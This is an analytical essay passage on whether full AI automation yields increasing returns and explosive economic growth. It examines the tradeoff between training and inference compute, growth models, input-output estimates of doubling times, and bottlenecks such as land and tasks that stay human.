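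The exchange rate between training and inference also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training of the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on tau2-bench the smaller one gained more. Extra inference does not always help. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can organize scattered information, found that combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra tripled the cost without a clear improvement. Using the answer key to pick the best run added 4.5 points, so some runs were better than others, but the methods for combining them could not exploit this. A theoretical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly implies that extra inference is a better investment than extra training if the task is easy enough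 and a reliable judge selects the answers.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output of a large one, is harder to assess. It adds to the cost of training but makes inference cheaper. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell about threefold over those eight months, after accounting for a higher price per token. Distillation probably contributed, but so did better algorithms and chips, and the fall in cost doesn't isolate the effect of each. Epoch AI also says that distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the savings on ordinary work may be smaller.

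### What company budgets imply about c

Companies' computing budgets provide an indirect check on c. Suppose c is 1 and a company uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference. It could get the same output by using 10 units for each, which would reduce the total from 101 to 20. In general, a company that minimizes the cost of producing a given output will use c times as much computation for training as for inference, so c can be estimated from the ratio of the two.

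According to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, 1.5 times the $2.7 billion it spent on inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, which suggests a ratio of R&D to inference spending of about 2 or more. The ratio was 3.7 at the Chinese company MiniMax and 20 at its competitor Z.ai, which had very little revenue.

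These ratios probably overstate c, because companies train models for the customers they expect next year and spend much of the research budget on experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines MiniMax and Z.ai. If final runs made up a third of Anthropic's research computing in 2025, its ratio would be 0.5 instead of 1.5. The budgets are hard to reconcile with a c of 0.05, but they are consistent with either 0.5 or 1.5. Doubling all the chips would multiply output by 2.8 if c is 0.5 and by 5.7 if c is 1.5.

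### Keeping training and inference in balance

Every known technique works only over a limited range. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that combinations of techniques could save two to three orders of magnitude in most tasks, and that new techniques would raise this to at most four. The derivation of I × T^c, however, reduces training to a single unit.

Epoch AI answers that the trade only has to work while the ratio of training to inference stays between two fixed bounds. Suppose c is 1 and the ratio T/I can vary between 1/2 and 2. A company starts with 2 units of training and 1 of inference. It runs four times as many copies, which raises inference to 4, quadruples output and lowers the ratio to 1/2. It then doubles training to 4 and halves inference to 2, which leaves output unchanged and returns the ratio to 2. Training and inference have both doubled, output has quadrupled, and the company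 can repeat the cycle.

For any bounds k₁ and k₂, one such cycle multiplies both kinds of computation by

h = (k₂/k₁)^(1/(1+c))

and output by h^(1+c). (Epoch AI's essay prints the exponent in h as 1 + c, but the steps of its proof require the reciprocal.) Returns are therefore increasing even if the bounds are close together.

This argument doesn't require lopsided budgets, but the trade can still run out. With c at 1, every cycle in the example halves the inference used per unit of output, so the company steadily uses up the trade's range for any given task. A range of two to three orders of magnitude allows seven to ten halvings, or fewer if the company has already used part of it. Epoch AI accepts that the process must end and claims increasing returns only for some number of doublings.

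It must end partly because every unit of output requires some minimum of computation. A model needs at least about one operation to produce a token. GPT-3 needed about 300 billion, so reaching that minimum would take 38 halvings, and other limits will matter much sooner. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that a model cannot usefully shrink below about 30% of the size that minimizes training cost. Another study found that models below a critical size never learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they are trained on, because common tasks use up their capacity.

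Harder tasks may restart the process. A model with little left to gain at routine programming may have just become able to design a chip, at enormous expense, and further training can make chip design cheaper. Whether new tasks keep arriving fast enough to hold the average c near 1 is an empirical question that we can't answer from measurements on fixed tests.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) accepts a one-for-one trade between training and inference but still predicts diminishing returns to computation. This is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion of increasing returns because *Meek Models* considers how much a model's answers improve, while Epoch AI counts how much work of a given quality the chips can do.

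### Prices and other capital

With c at 1, doubling the chips quadruples the quantity of AI work, but revenue less than doubles if the price of that work falls by more than half. Revenue more than doubles only if a 1% fall in price raises the quantity that customers buy by more than 2%. Epoch AI's derivation sets prices aside. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which suggests that customers are not yet running out of uses for AI work. That could change if AI work became abundant while the goods and services used alongside it did not.

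Chips are also only part of the capital stock. A trained model can be copied onto more chips at almost no cost, but each additional warehouse robot needs its own arms and motors. Suppose AI computation accounts for a constant share s of production costs in a fully automated economy, and other machines account for the rest. Doubling all capital then multiplies output by 2^(1+sc), so the capital elasticity of productivity is s × c instead of c. If c is 1, computation would have to make up about a third of all costs for this effect to match the 0.32 from research. If its share were 10%, doubling the capital stock would raise productivity by about 7%.

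Even that could be enough to produce increasing returns. If land's share of income is 5%, s × c only has to exceed 0.05. Computation would then need to account for just over 5% of costs if c is 1, or just over 10% if c is 0.5.

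## Turning the elasticity into a growth path

The capital elasticity of productivity measures how much productivity rises with the capital stock. Predicting when those gains would arrive also requires knowing how fast an automated economy would grow before A rises. Data on American industry suggest that capital would double every year or two at this starting rate.

### A steady rate under constant returns

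Suppose that machines do all the work and that β is 1, so output is A × K. The economy invests a share s of its output, and a fraction δ (delta) of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate

g = s × A − δ

If A is fixed, this rate is constant, and economists call this an AK model. A higher saving rate permanently raises the growth rate in an AK economy, whereas in a human economy it makes people richer without changing long-run growth.

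Erdil and Besiroglu use a version of the model with separate stocks of AI workers and other capital. They estimate that the computing needed to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, output grows by more than 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done. The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body, and by the same formula, adding a $30,000 robot for each worker raises the required saving rate to about 43%.

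Other estimates of the steady rate differ widely. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that factories can double their capital in a few weeks to a few months and suggests that an AK economy could plausibly double every month or so. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots would take about a year to double with current physical technology. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

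### Measuring the rate with input-output tables

The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It combines government tables of what each American industry buys from every other with data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

The method is easiest to follow with a single industry. Suppose that making $1 of output a year uses up 45 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires $1 of capital. If nobody consumes anything, 50 cents is left over to build new capital, so the industry can grow by 50% a year. With many industries, output becomes a list of quantities, x, and the requirements become tables:

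x = Mx + Dx + gBx

Here M is the materials each industry uses, D is the replacement of worn-out capital, and B is the capital each industry needs. The solution gives the highest rate, g, at which all industries can grow together, and the mix of industries that achieves it. In that mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1% today.

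Binder's tables cover 398 sectors and date from 2017. The calculation assumes no foreign trade and no technical progress beyond automation. A $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four workers, and a $425,000 share of a data center replaces about 130. The data center figure depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

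The table shows annual growth rates as Binder adds one complication at a time. At "emergency" use, factories run day and night, as they might in wartime, and stop only for necessary maintenance.

| Assumption added | Current use | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, full reinvestment | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
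| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to enter service, structures 6 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These are continuously compounded rates. A rate of 0.59 means output rises by about 80% a year and doubles in 1.2 years. At 0.32, output doubles in 2.2 years and rises by 38% a year, which still exceeds the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

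The result is not specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures are unreliable.

The estimate is more sensitive to the cost of machine labor. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46. Binder writes in the later article on the same research that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 40%.

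The difference from a doubling time of one month probably comes from looking at whole supply chains. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that the capital in the steel industry can produce enough steel to replace itself in about 18 days, even counting the steel its suppliers need. But a steel mill also needs power stations, machinery and buildings, and the economy can grow only as fast as all of these together.

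Binder considers the baseline conservative because industry chose its 2017 methods when labor was expensive and capital was cheap. Removing the offices, driver's cabs and personnel departments that only human workers need raises the emergency rate from 0.79 to 1.15 before accounting for construction delays. If industry also ran every factory as well as the best ones, built cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and used more labor for each machine, the rate would be about 1.3 to 1.4 with realistic delays included. Allowing some industries to return to older methods raises it to between 1.7 and 1.8. A 1947 steel mill, for instance, employed many more workers but tied up less capital per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robots make labor cheap.

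With these changes, Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The savings on offices are the most secure part of this estimate. The limits on how cheaply each type of machine could be built are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. None of these changes produces increasing returns, because each raises the steady growth rate once and then leaves it constant.

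According to an introduction to a repost of Forethought's podcast interview with Binder, these analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That description is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation and covers only what production methods allow.

### How much the economy reinvests

The last row of the table depends on how people weigh present consumption against future consumption. Binder uses the Ramsey model, a standard account of optimal saving, in which a steadily growing economy chooses the rate

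g = (g_max − ρ)/η

where g_max is the rate with full reinvestment. The discount rate, ρ (rho), measures how much less people value consumption a year from now, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's figures fit a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. The resulting rate of 0.32 corresponds to reinvesting about 54% of the output that remains after replacing worn-out capital.

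Published estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which would put the growth rate between 0.25 and 0.49 with the same ρ. The model also assumes a single planner for an isolated economy. Binder argues that competition would raise saving. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the second's output after two years.

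Erdil and Besiroglu note that automation might also raise saving by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot. It could equally lower saving, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to limit their spending now.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the economy can grow only as fast as people want more things, and asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that factories can keep building factories without consumer demand, and that their owners might want them for an arms race. The first reader accepted that this was possible but did not see it as the normal extension of today's economy. The objection is a good reason to doubt full reinvestment. It is weaker against the growth rate of 0.32 a year, because consumption then also doubles every 2.2 years, though this still assumes that people keep finding uses for the extra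 goods.

Binder's August article reports that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This implies a growth rate of about 0.83 a year with full reinvestment, close to the table's figures before mining costs and delays. With a full-reinvestment rate of 0.59, reinvesting half would give a doubling time of 28 months, so 0.32 is the better baseline for what follows.

### Adding increasing returns

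If A rises as capital accumulates, the growth rate rises too. A simple way to express this is

g = g₀ × (K/K₀)^e

where g₀ and K₀ are the initial growth rate and capital stock, and e is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when capital rises by 1%. Solving for the capital stock after t years gives

K/K₀ = (1 − e × g₀ × t)^(−1/e)

The term in brackets reaches zero after 1/(e × g₀) years, when the capital stock in the model becomes infinite. Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. For g₀, the table uses Binder's rate with consumption, 0.32, which equals the most widely used value of r only by coincidence.

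| e | First doubling, years | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Capital after 5 years | Years until the model diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.00 | 5 times | never |
| 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 8 times | 13 |
| 0.32 | 1.9 | 0.80 | 9 times | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.71 | 25 times | 6 |

Increasing returns hardly affect the first doubling of capital, but their effect accumulates. With an e of 0.32, capital grows a thousandfold in under nine years, compared with almost 22 years at a constant growth rate. A forecast for the first two or three years of full automation therefore depends mainly on g₀, while a forecast for the second decade depends heavily on e.

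Saving affects the dates as much as e does. With full reinvestment, g₀ rises from 0.32 to 0.59, and the model with e = 0.32 diverges after 5.3 years instead of 9.8.

### The elasticity while growth is accelerating

The right value for e is the path elasticity, the ratio of A's growth rate to capital's growth rate while both are rising. The long-run capital elasticity, r, is generally the wrong value because it describes how A responds once research has caught up with a given capital stock, and in an accelerating economy research never catches up.

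To derive it, let β be 1 and ignore depreciation, so that capital grows at the rate s × A. If a fixed fraction of the machines does research, A grows in proportion to A^(−φ) × K^λ. On a path where A grows e times as fast as capital,

e × s × A = constant × A^(−φ) × K^λ

Collecting the powers of A gives A^(1+φ) on one side and K^λ on the other, so A is proportional to K^e with

e = λ/(1 + φ)

With λ = 1 and φ = 3.1, this is 1/4.1, or about 0.24, compared with a long-run elasticity of 0.32. The extra 1 in the denominator appears because A's growth rate has to keep rising. Some of the additional research goes into speeding up A's growth, which leaves less to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

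If research receives a fixed share of output instead, the same steps give

e = λ/(1 + φ − λ)

which is about 0.32 with the same numbers. The long-run elasticity in this case is 0.48, so the path elasticity is again lower. It matches the r of 0.32 only because λ is 1, which makes the denominator equal to φ.

The path elasticity also depends on λ and φ separately, not only on their ratio. A λ of 0.5 with a φ of 1.55 would fit Bloom and colleagues' data just as well. When machines do the research, these values give a path elasticity of about 0.20 instead of 0.24, and divergence after 16 years instead of 13. The meta-analysis values of 0.2 for both exponents, which make r equal to 1, give a path elasticity of only 0.17. Each doubling of capital would eventually bring this economy a far larger gain, but because λ is so low, adding researchers speeds up research only a little, and the gain comes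 too slowly to affect the path much.

Scarce land lowers e as well. For β below 1, the elasticity of the growth rate is

e = (λ − φ × (1 − β))/(1 + φ)

when machines do the research. This is positive exactly when β + r is above 1, the condition for accelerating growth derived earlier. With a β of 0.95, e falls from 0.24 to 0.21 and divergence moves from 13 years to 15.

An economy does not start on this path, either. Total factor productivity has recently grown by about 1% a year. If it is still growing at that rate when capital starts to grow at 0.32 a year, the ratio of productivity growth to capital growth is only 0.03. In the version where machines do the research, this ratio rises to about 0.13 after three doublings of capital and 0.20 after five, and the model diverges after about 18 years instead of 13. But full automation might increase research effort many times over at the outset,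 in which case productivity would start growing much faster and the model would diverge sooner, so 13 years is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Epoch AI's chip economy

The same lag appears in the model with which Epoch AI illustrates its argument about training once and running many copies. The only capital in this model is computer chips, and AI systems make the chips. A fraction q of the chips does training and the rest does the work of production. Chips never wear out, and the economy invests all its output in more of them:

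growth of K per unit of time = (1 − q) × K × T^c

growth of T per unit of time = q × K

Here T is the computation spent on training so far, and c is the exchange rate between training and inference. Epoch AI plots the case where c is 1, q is ½, and both K and T start at 1. This case has an exact solution.

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that K rises by T for each unit increase in T. Since both start at 1,

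K = (T² + 1)/2

Substituting this into the second equation makes T grow by (T² + 1)/4 per unit of time, and the solution is

T = tan((t + π)/4)

Both quantities become infinite at t = π, or about 3.14. The units are arbitrary, so this isn't a number of years.

Along the path, T² is nearly proportional to K once both are large, so training computation T grows only as the square root of the number of chips K. This contradicts Epoch AI's informal explanation of the acceleration, in which T doubles every time K doubles and so raises the growth rate of K by a factor of 2^c.

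| Chips, K | Training computation, T | Time reached | Rise in T during this doubling of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.05 | 73% |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.70 | 53% |
| 8 | 3.87 | 2.13 | 46% |
| 16 | 5.57 | 2.43 | 44% |

The rise per doubling approaches 41%. If T doubled with K, the model would diverge at t = 2. The informal argument would be correct for steady exponential growth, in which accumulated training grows at the same rate as the stock of chips. When growth accelerates, most of the chips are so new that they have had little time to train anything, and T grows more slowly than K.

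Epoch AI's conclusion that growth is hyperbolic still holds. In general, the growth rate of chips rises with an elasticity e = c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 when c is 1 and 0.33 when c is 0.5. The e = 0.5 case in the earlier table corresponds to an economy that consists entirely of chips, with c = 1. If computing accounts for only 10% of production costs, e falls to about 0.09, and an economy that starts growing at 0.32 a year would take 34 years to diverge through this effect alone.

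The model also treats all past training as if it had gone into a single AI system that keeps improving. Companies often train new systems from scratch, so some earlier computation is lost, and T would grow more slowly than the equations imply.

### Construction delays and the infinite value

No real economy could reach the infinite value, but the date of divergence usefully summarizes how quickly growth accelerates, as long as one remembers that most of the growth comes late. With an e of 0.32, capital is about 9 times its initial level halfway to that date and about 1,300 times with a tenth of the time remaining. Whatever stops growth in that last tenth makes little difference to the earlier part of the path.

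Even without any shortage of resources, construction delays would prevent the infinity. Suppose that every machine takes L years to enter service. The capital that enters service today then comes from the output of an economy that was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), where this e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If the economy could grow at rate a without delays, its actual growth rate solves

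g = a × e^(−gL)

A delay of 0.3 years reduces Binder's emergency rate of 0.70 to 0.59, which matches the result of the full calculation with separate delays for structures and equipment. The delay slows growth only a little at this rate, but much more as growth accelerates.

| A relative to its initial level | Growth rate without delay | Growth rate with a delay of 0.3 years | Doubling time with delay |
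|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 10 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 3 months |
| 100 | 70 | 7.5 | 5 weeks |

Once growth is fast, multiplying A by ten adds a roughly fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. As long as the delay never falls below some minimum, growth can accelerate indefinitely but capital stays finite at every date, because the capital that enters service in any period shorter than that minimum depends on output from before the period began.

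Erdil and Besiroglu also tested investment delays in their model with constant returns and found that they reduced growth only slightly. They let each year's effective investment be a moving average of past spending, so a little of every dollar takes effect immediately. With increasing returns, that kind of delay slows the acceleration, but output still becomes infinite in finite time. A fixed minimum delay is more realistic at very high growth rates, because a real factory produces nothing until it is finished.

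The simple growth formula therefore becomes unreliable when capital doubles about as fast as people or robots can build a factory. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With g₀ and e both at 0.32, the seventh doubling begins roughly seven years after the start, when capital is 64 times its initial level, and takes about six months. From around then, actual growth would fall increasingly short of the formula unless construction also became faster.

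Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that semiconductor factories would hold growth back because they take much longer to build than the average type of capital. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital stock, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by expanding production. In an economy growing steadily at a rate of 0.59, an industry with a three-year lead time must start about 6 times as many factories as it would with no lead time. At a growth rate of 2.9, it must start about 6,000 times as many. Binder's reply is therefore convincing for the baseline but not for an economy that has been accelerating for several years.

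Energy sets a more fundamental speed limit. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how quickly a power system could produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself. Binder's design uses batteries, a transmission network, and very thin solar panels that last one year instead of the usual 25. After counting the factories that make the parts and the time to build them, Binder estimates that the shortest possible doubling time is between ten days and a month. Some of the technology is not yet used at scale, and more complicated products such as chips could be slower to reproduce.

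If the energy limit on growth is 16 a year, one of Binder's intermediate estimates, a model with an e of 0.32 and an initial growth rate of 0.32 a year would reach it about ten weeks before diverging. Capital would by then be about 200,000 times its original level, so other constraints would almost certainly have become important much earlier.

The capital stock could also grow hyperbolically without GDP doing the same. Binder measures physical output because prices would change too much for GDP to be a good guide. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* argues that automation might raise or lower measured growth when it also brings new products. And if every task is essential, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, even infinite output from some tasks leaves total output finite.

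### Starting from today's economy

All these growth rates are for an economy that already has the mix of industries that grows fastest. Today's economy has too few machine-tool factories and steel mills for that, and too many shops and offices. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long it would take to shift to that mix.

In a simple version of the calculation, a new, fully automated sector starts with nothing, reinvests everything it makes and receives some investment from the rest of the economy each year. If that investment equals 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it equals 0.1% of GDP, output doubles in about twelve years. The amount matters so little because the new sector soon produces most of its own capital.

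The full version tracks 71 industries and finds the fastest feasible expansion that keeps consumption at or above today's level. Binder uses the output of utilities as a proxy for the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and the number of power stations grows slowly. The table's figures are based on emergency use and include the cost of robots and computing.

| Maximum share of output saved | Construction delay | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
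|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | one year | 6.7 | more than 10 |

Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because at that point the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Demolishing houses and shops to reuse their materials would gain a few months at most, because most buildings are in use and a house contains little that a factory needs.

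Binder acknowledges two omissions that work in opposite directions. Investors may take time to redirect their money after full automation becomes possible, and early robot builders may be slow. But companies would probably have built many of the necessary factories before that point, as AI improved.

The transition also delays the hyperbolic path. Binder's rate of 0.32 applies only once the economy has largely completed the transition, which takes about four or five years in the middle rows of the table. With an e of 0.32, divergence would come about 14 or 15 years after full automation instead of 10. It would come somewhat sooner if machines were already doing research during the transition, because A would have risen before the economy reached Binder's rate.

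## Testing the result against bottlenecks

The accelerating growth paths above assume that β stays close to 1 as the economy expands. With r = 0.32, growth accelerates only while β exceeds 0.68, and β falls whenever production depends on something that investment cannot increase. The most likely bottlenecks are natural resources and work that only people can do.

### Land, energy and minerals

In a fully automated economy, fixed inputs would have to receive 32% of income to end increasing returns. Trammell and Korinek put the share that natural resources receive today below 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore doubt that scarce land would prevent increasing returns. They review nine objections to explosive growth and consider most unlikely to be decisive, but they say that open questions, including physical bottlenecks in production, rule out high confidence.

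A small share could grow, however. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 1, each input keeps a constant share of income, as in the production functions above. If it is below 1, every input is essential, and an input's share grows as it becomes scarcer relative to the others. Suppose the elasticity between machines and land is 0.5 and land starts with 5% of income. Once machines produce nine times as much as before, land's share reaches 32% and returns stop increasing. With A fixed, output is then 6.4 times its original level, and no number of machines could raise it more than 20-fold.

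Economies have found substitutes for scarce land, as Britain probably did when coal and steam replaced energy from fields and forests. But these substitutes took generations to develop, and an economy that doubles every two years could run short of an input before it finds a replacement.

Energy and minerals are less fixed than land because more capital can produce more of both. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries several thousand times the energy that people use, so energy use could double about twelve times before reaching that limit. Miners who run out of good ore can dig poorer ore with more equipment. In Binder's calculations, doubling the capital that mining and fuel production need reduces the growth rate by only about a tenth.

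### Tasks that stay human

The economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet still needs four musicians, so concerts become more expensive as other work becomes more productive. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

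Consider an economy in which machines do 90% of the work, measured by cost, and the supply of human labor is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task is 0.5, output is

Y = 1/(0.9/M + 0.1/H)

where M is the output of the automated tasks and H the output of the human ones. Both start at 1. As M grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the second stays at 0.1, so output can never rise more than tenfold. In this economy, β is the automated tasks' share of income.

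| Output of automated tasks | Total output | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.08 |

With an r of 0.32, returns are increasing at first, since β + r is 1.22. They stop increasing after just over two doublings of machine output. Growth can continue beyond that point, but it no longer accelerates.

The table holds A fixed and assumes that new ideas would help people as much as machines. If ideas improve only the machines, they raise only M, and the tenfold limit is absolute. The threshold for β is then 0.76, and the economy reaches it when the automated tasks produce 2.9 times as much as at the start.

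The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output | Output of automated tasks when β reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 76 |
| 1 | no limit | never |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a general formula for the limit. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of income, output would rise by a factor of

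(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer. Tasks that a person could do remotely on a computer account for about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity at all of them would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by about 19% if σ is 0.3 (the paper prints 18%). The formula holds everything else constant, including the capital stock and the pace of research, so the full effect of such a change would be larger.

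Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. They base it on estimates of how easily capital can replace labor, which include an average of 0.3 from a survey of many studies and values between 0.4 and 0.7 from more recent work. These estimates should be upper limits for σ, because firms can also replace labor by automating more tasks.

Computing also shows signs of bottlenecks. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as we would expect if cheap computing cannot make up for a shortage of other things. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May, Jones (2026) adds the example of radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recommended in 2016 that hospitals stop training them, but their numbers and pay have since risen. Jones attributes this to the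 parts of the job other than reading scans.

### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti's larger aim is to measure past automation and use the results to project the effects of AI. Their model has a fixed list of tasks, and firms use a machine or a person for each, whichever is cheaper. Productivity can rise because machines improve, because people improve, or for other reasons such as better-quality products.

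To separate these sources, they need to know which tasks industry had automated at each date, but no statistical agency collects this data. So they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least a hundred essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks.

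They also assume that the tasks firms automate next have labor costs at or above the average. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for machines.

A firm automates a task at the point where a machine and a person cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine improves faster than the person would have. For private business since 1950, the accounting is

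growth of A = baseline growth + capital's share × machines' lead

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The baseline covers improvements in people's own work and all other sources. Machines' lead is the growth rate of machine productivity minus that of human productivity. Strictly, −0.1% is an upper limit and 3.6% is a lower limit. If firms had stopped automating new tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had improved just as quickly, at least 87% of the later growth in A would not have happened.

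The weakest part of this evidence is the series from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti called the "weak link" in their results in the January 2026 version of the paper. The estimated minimum for machines' lead was then 5 percentage points a year across sectors, and by March it had fallen to 3. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum in private business drops to 0.1 points, and the baseline could account for nearly all productivity growth. The historical finding therefore depends on whether a language model can judge how much of a given task American firms had automated in a year such as 1957.

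### Projections from past automation

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a research sector whose ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Research uses the same goods as consumption and investment, so automating production automates research too. Following Bloom and colleagues, they assume that doubling research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 26%.

They consider two speeds of progress. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 points a year faster than people, as they have historically. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people. The table compares three rounds of results, the most recent from Jones's May talk.

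| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical speed: income per person in 2040, relative to trend | +4% | +3% | +4% |
| Historical speed: income per person in 2060, relative to trend | +19% | +13% | +15% |
| Computer-industry speed: annual growth by 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13% |

At the historical speed, growth in the March version rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. At the faster speed, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. But this case begins in 2020 with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the actual rate. Its dates are better read as the number of years after machines everywhere start to improve like computers, which has not happened yet.

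At each speed, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second. At the historical speed, however, all three paths look the same for about 75 years. For this century, then, how fast firms automate other tasks matters much more than whether people keep some tasks permanently.

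A single number, Φ (capital phi, unrelated to the φ above), determines whether growth explodes in the third case. It does so if Φ exceeds 1. Rearranging Jones and Tonetti's formula gives

Φ = r/(1 − β)

so Φ is above 1 exactly when β + r is. Here β is capital's share of income, and it settles at 0.36 even when people do almost nothing, because the last human tasks become so valuable. At the historical speed, Φ is 0.95, which corresponds to an r of 0.61 and a sum of 0.97. At the speed of the computer industry, Φ is 2.06 and the sum is 1.68.

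An r of 0.61 is nearly twice the usual 0.32 because Jones and Tonetti apply Bloom and colleagues' returns to a stock of ideas that grows by 1% a year, and these ideas raise A by about 1.8% a year. With an r of 0.32, the sum would be far below 1 and growth would accelerate even less, so their slow projections do not come from pessimism about research.

They test how the historical results change under other assumptions but do not rerun the projections under them. Their approximate formula for Φ, which uses the automation rate, σ and current growth, allows a rough check of the projections.

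| Assumption | Machines' lead, points a year | Growth in A lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Approximate Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% | 0.8 |
| σ = 0.3 (baseline) | 3.6 | 87% | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% | 1.3 |
| Automation half as fast | 0.1 | – | 0.6 |

A loss above 100% means A would have fallen. Every row is compatible with some published estimate or plausible measurement error, and Φ is above 1 in some rows and below 1 in others.

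Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* quotes a σ of 0.2 from the paper, which would make Φ about 0.9. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because robots should be able to do general human labor by about 2030. On this view, σ stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are not human. For labor, this is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes when machines do every task. But σ would still matter for scarce land or energy, and the blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

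The disagreement is therefore mostly about dates. The post rightly notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Its date for robots is less well supported. It takes a trend that the research group METR measured on cognitive tasks and applies it to physical work, with little evidence, beyond some recent progress in robot dexterity, that the trend carries over.

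### A network of research sectors

Davidson and colleagues find much faster growth in a model that links separate research sectors for AI software, computing hardware and other technology. Better chips, for example, can run more AI researchers, who then improve software and chip design.

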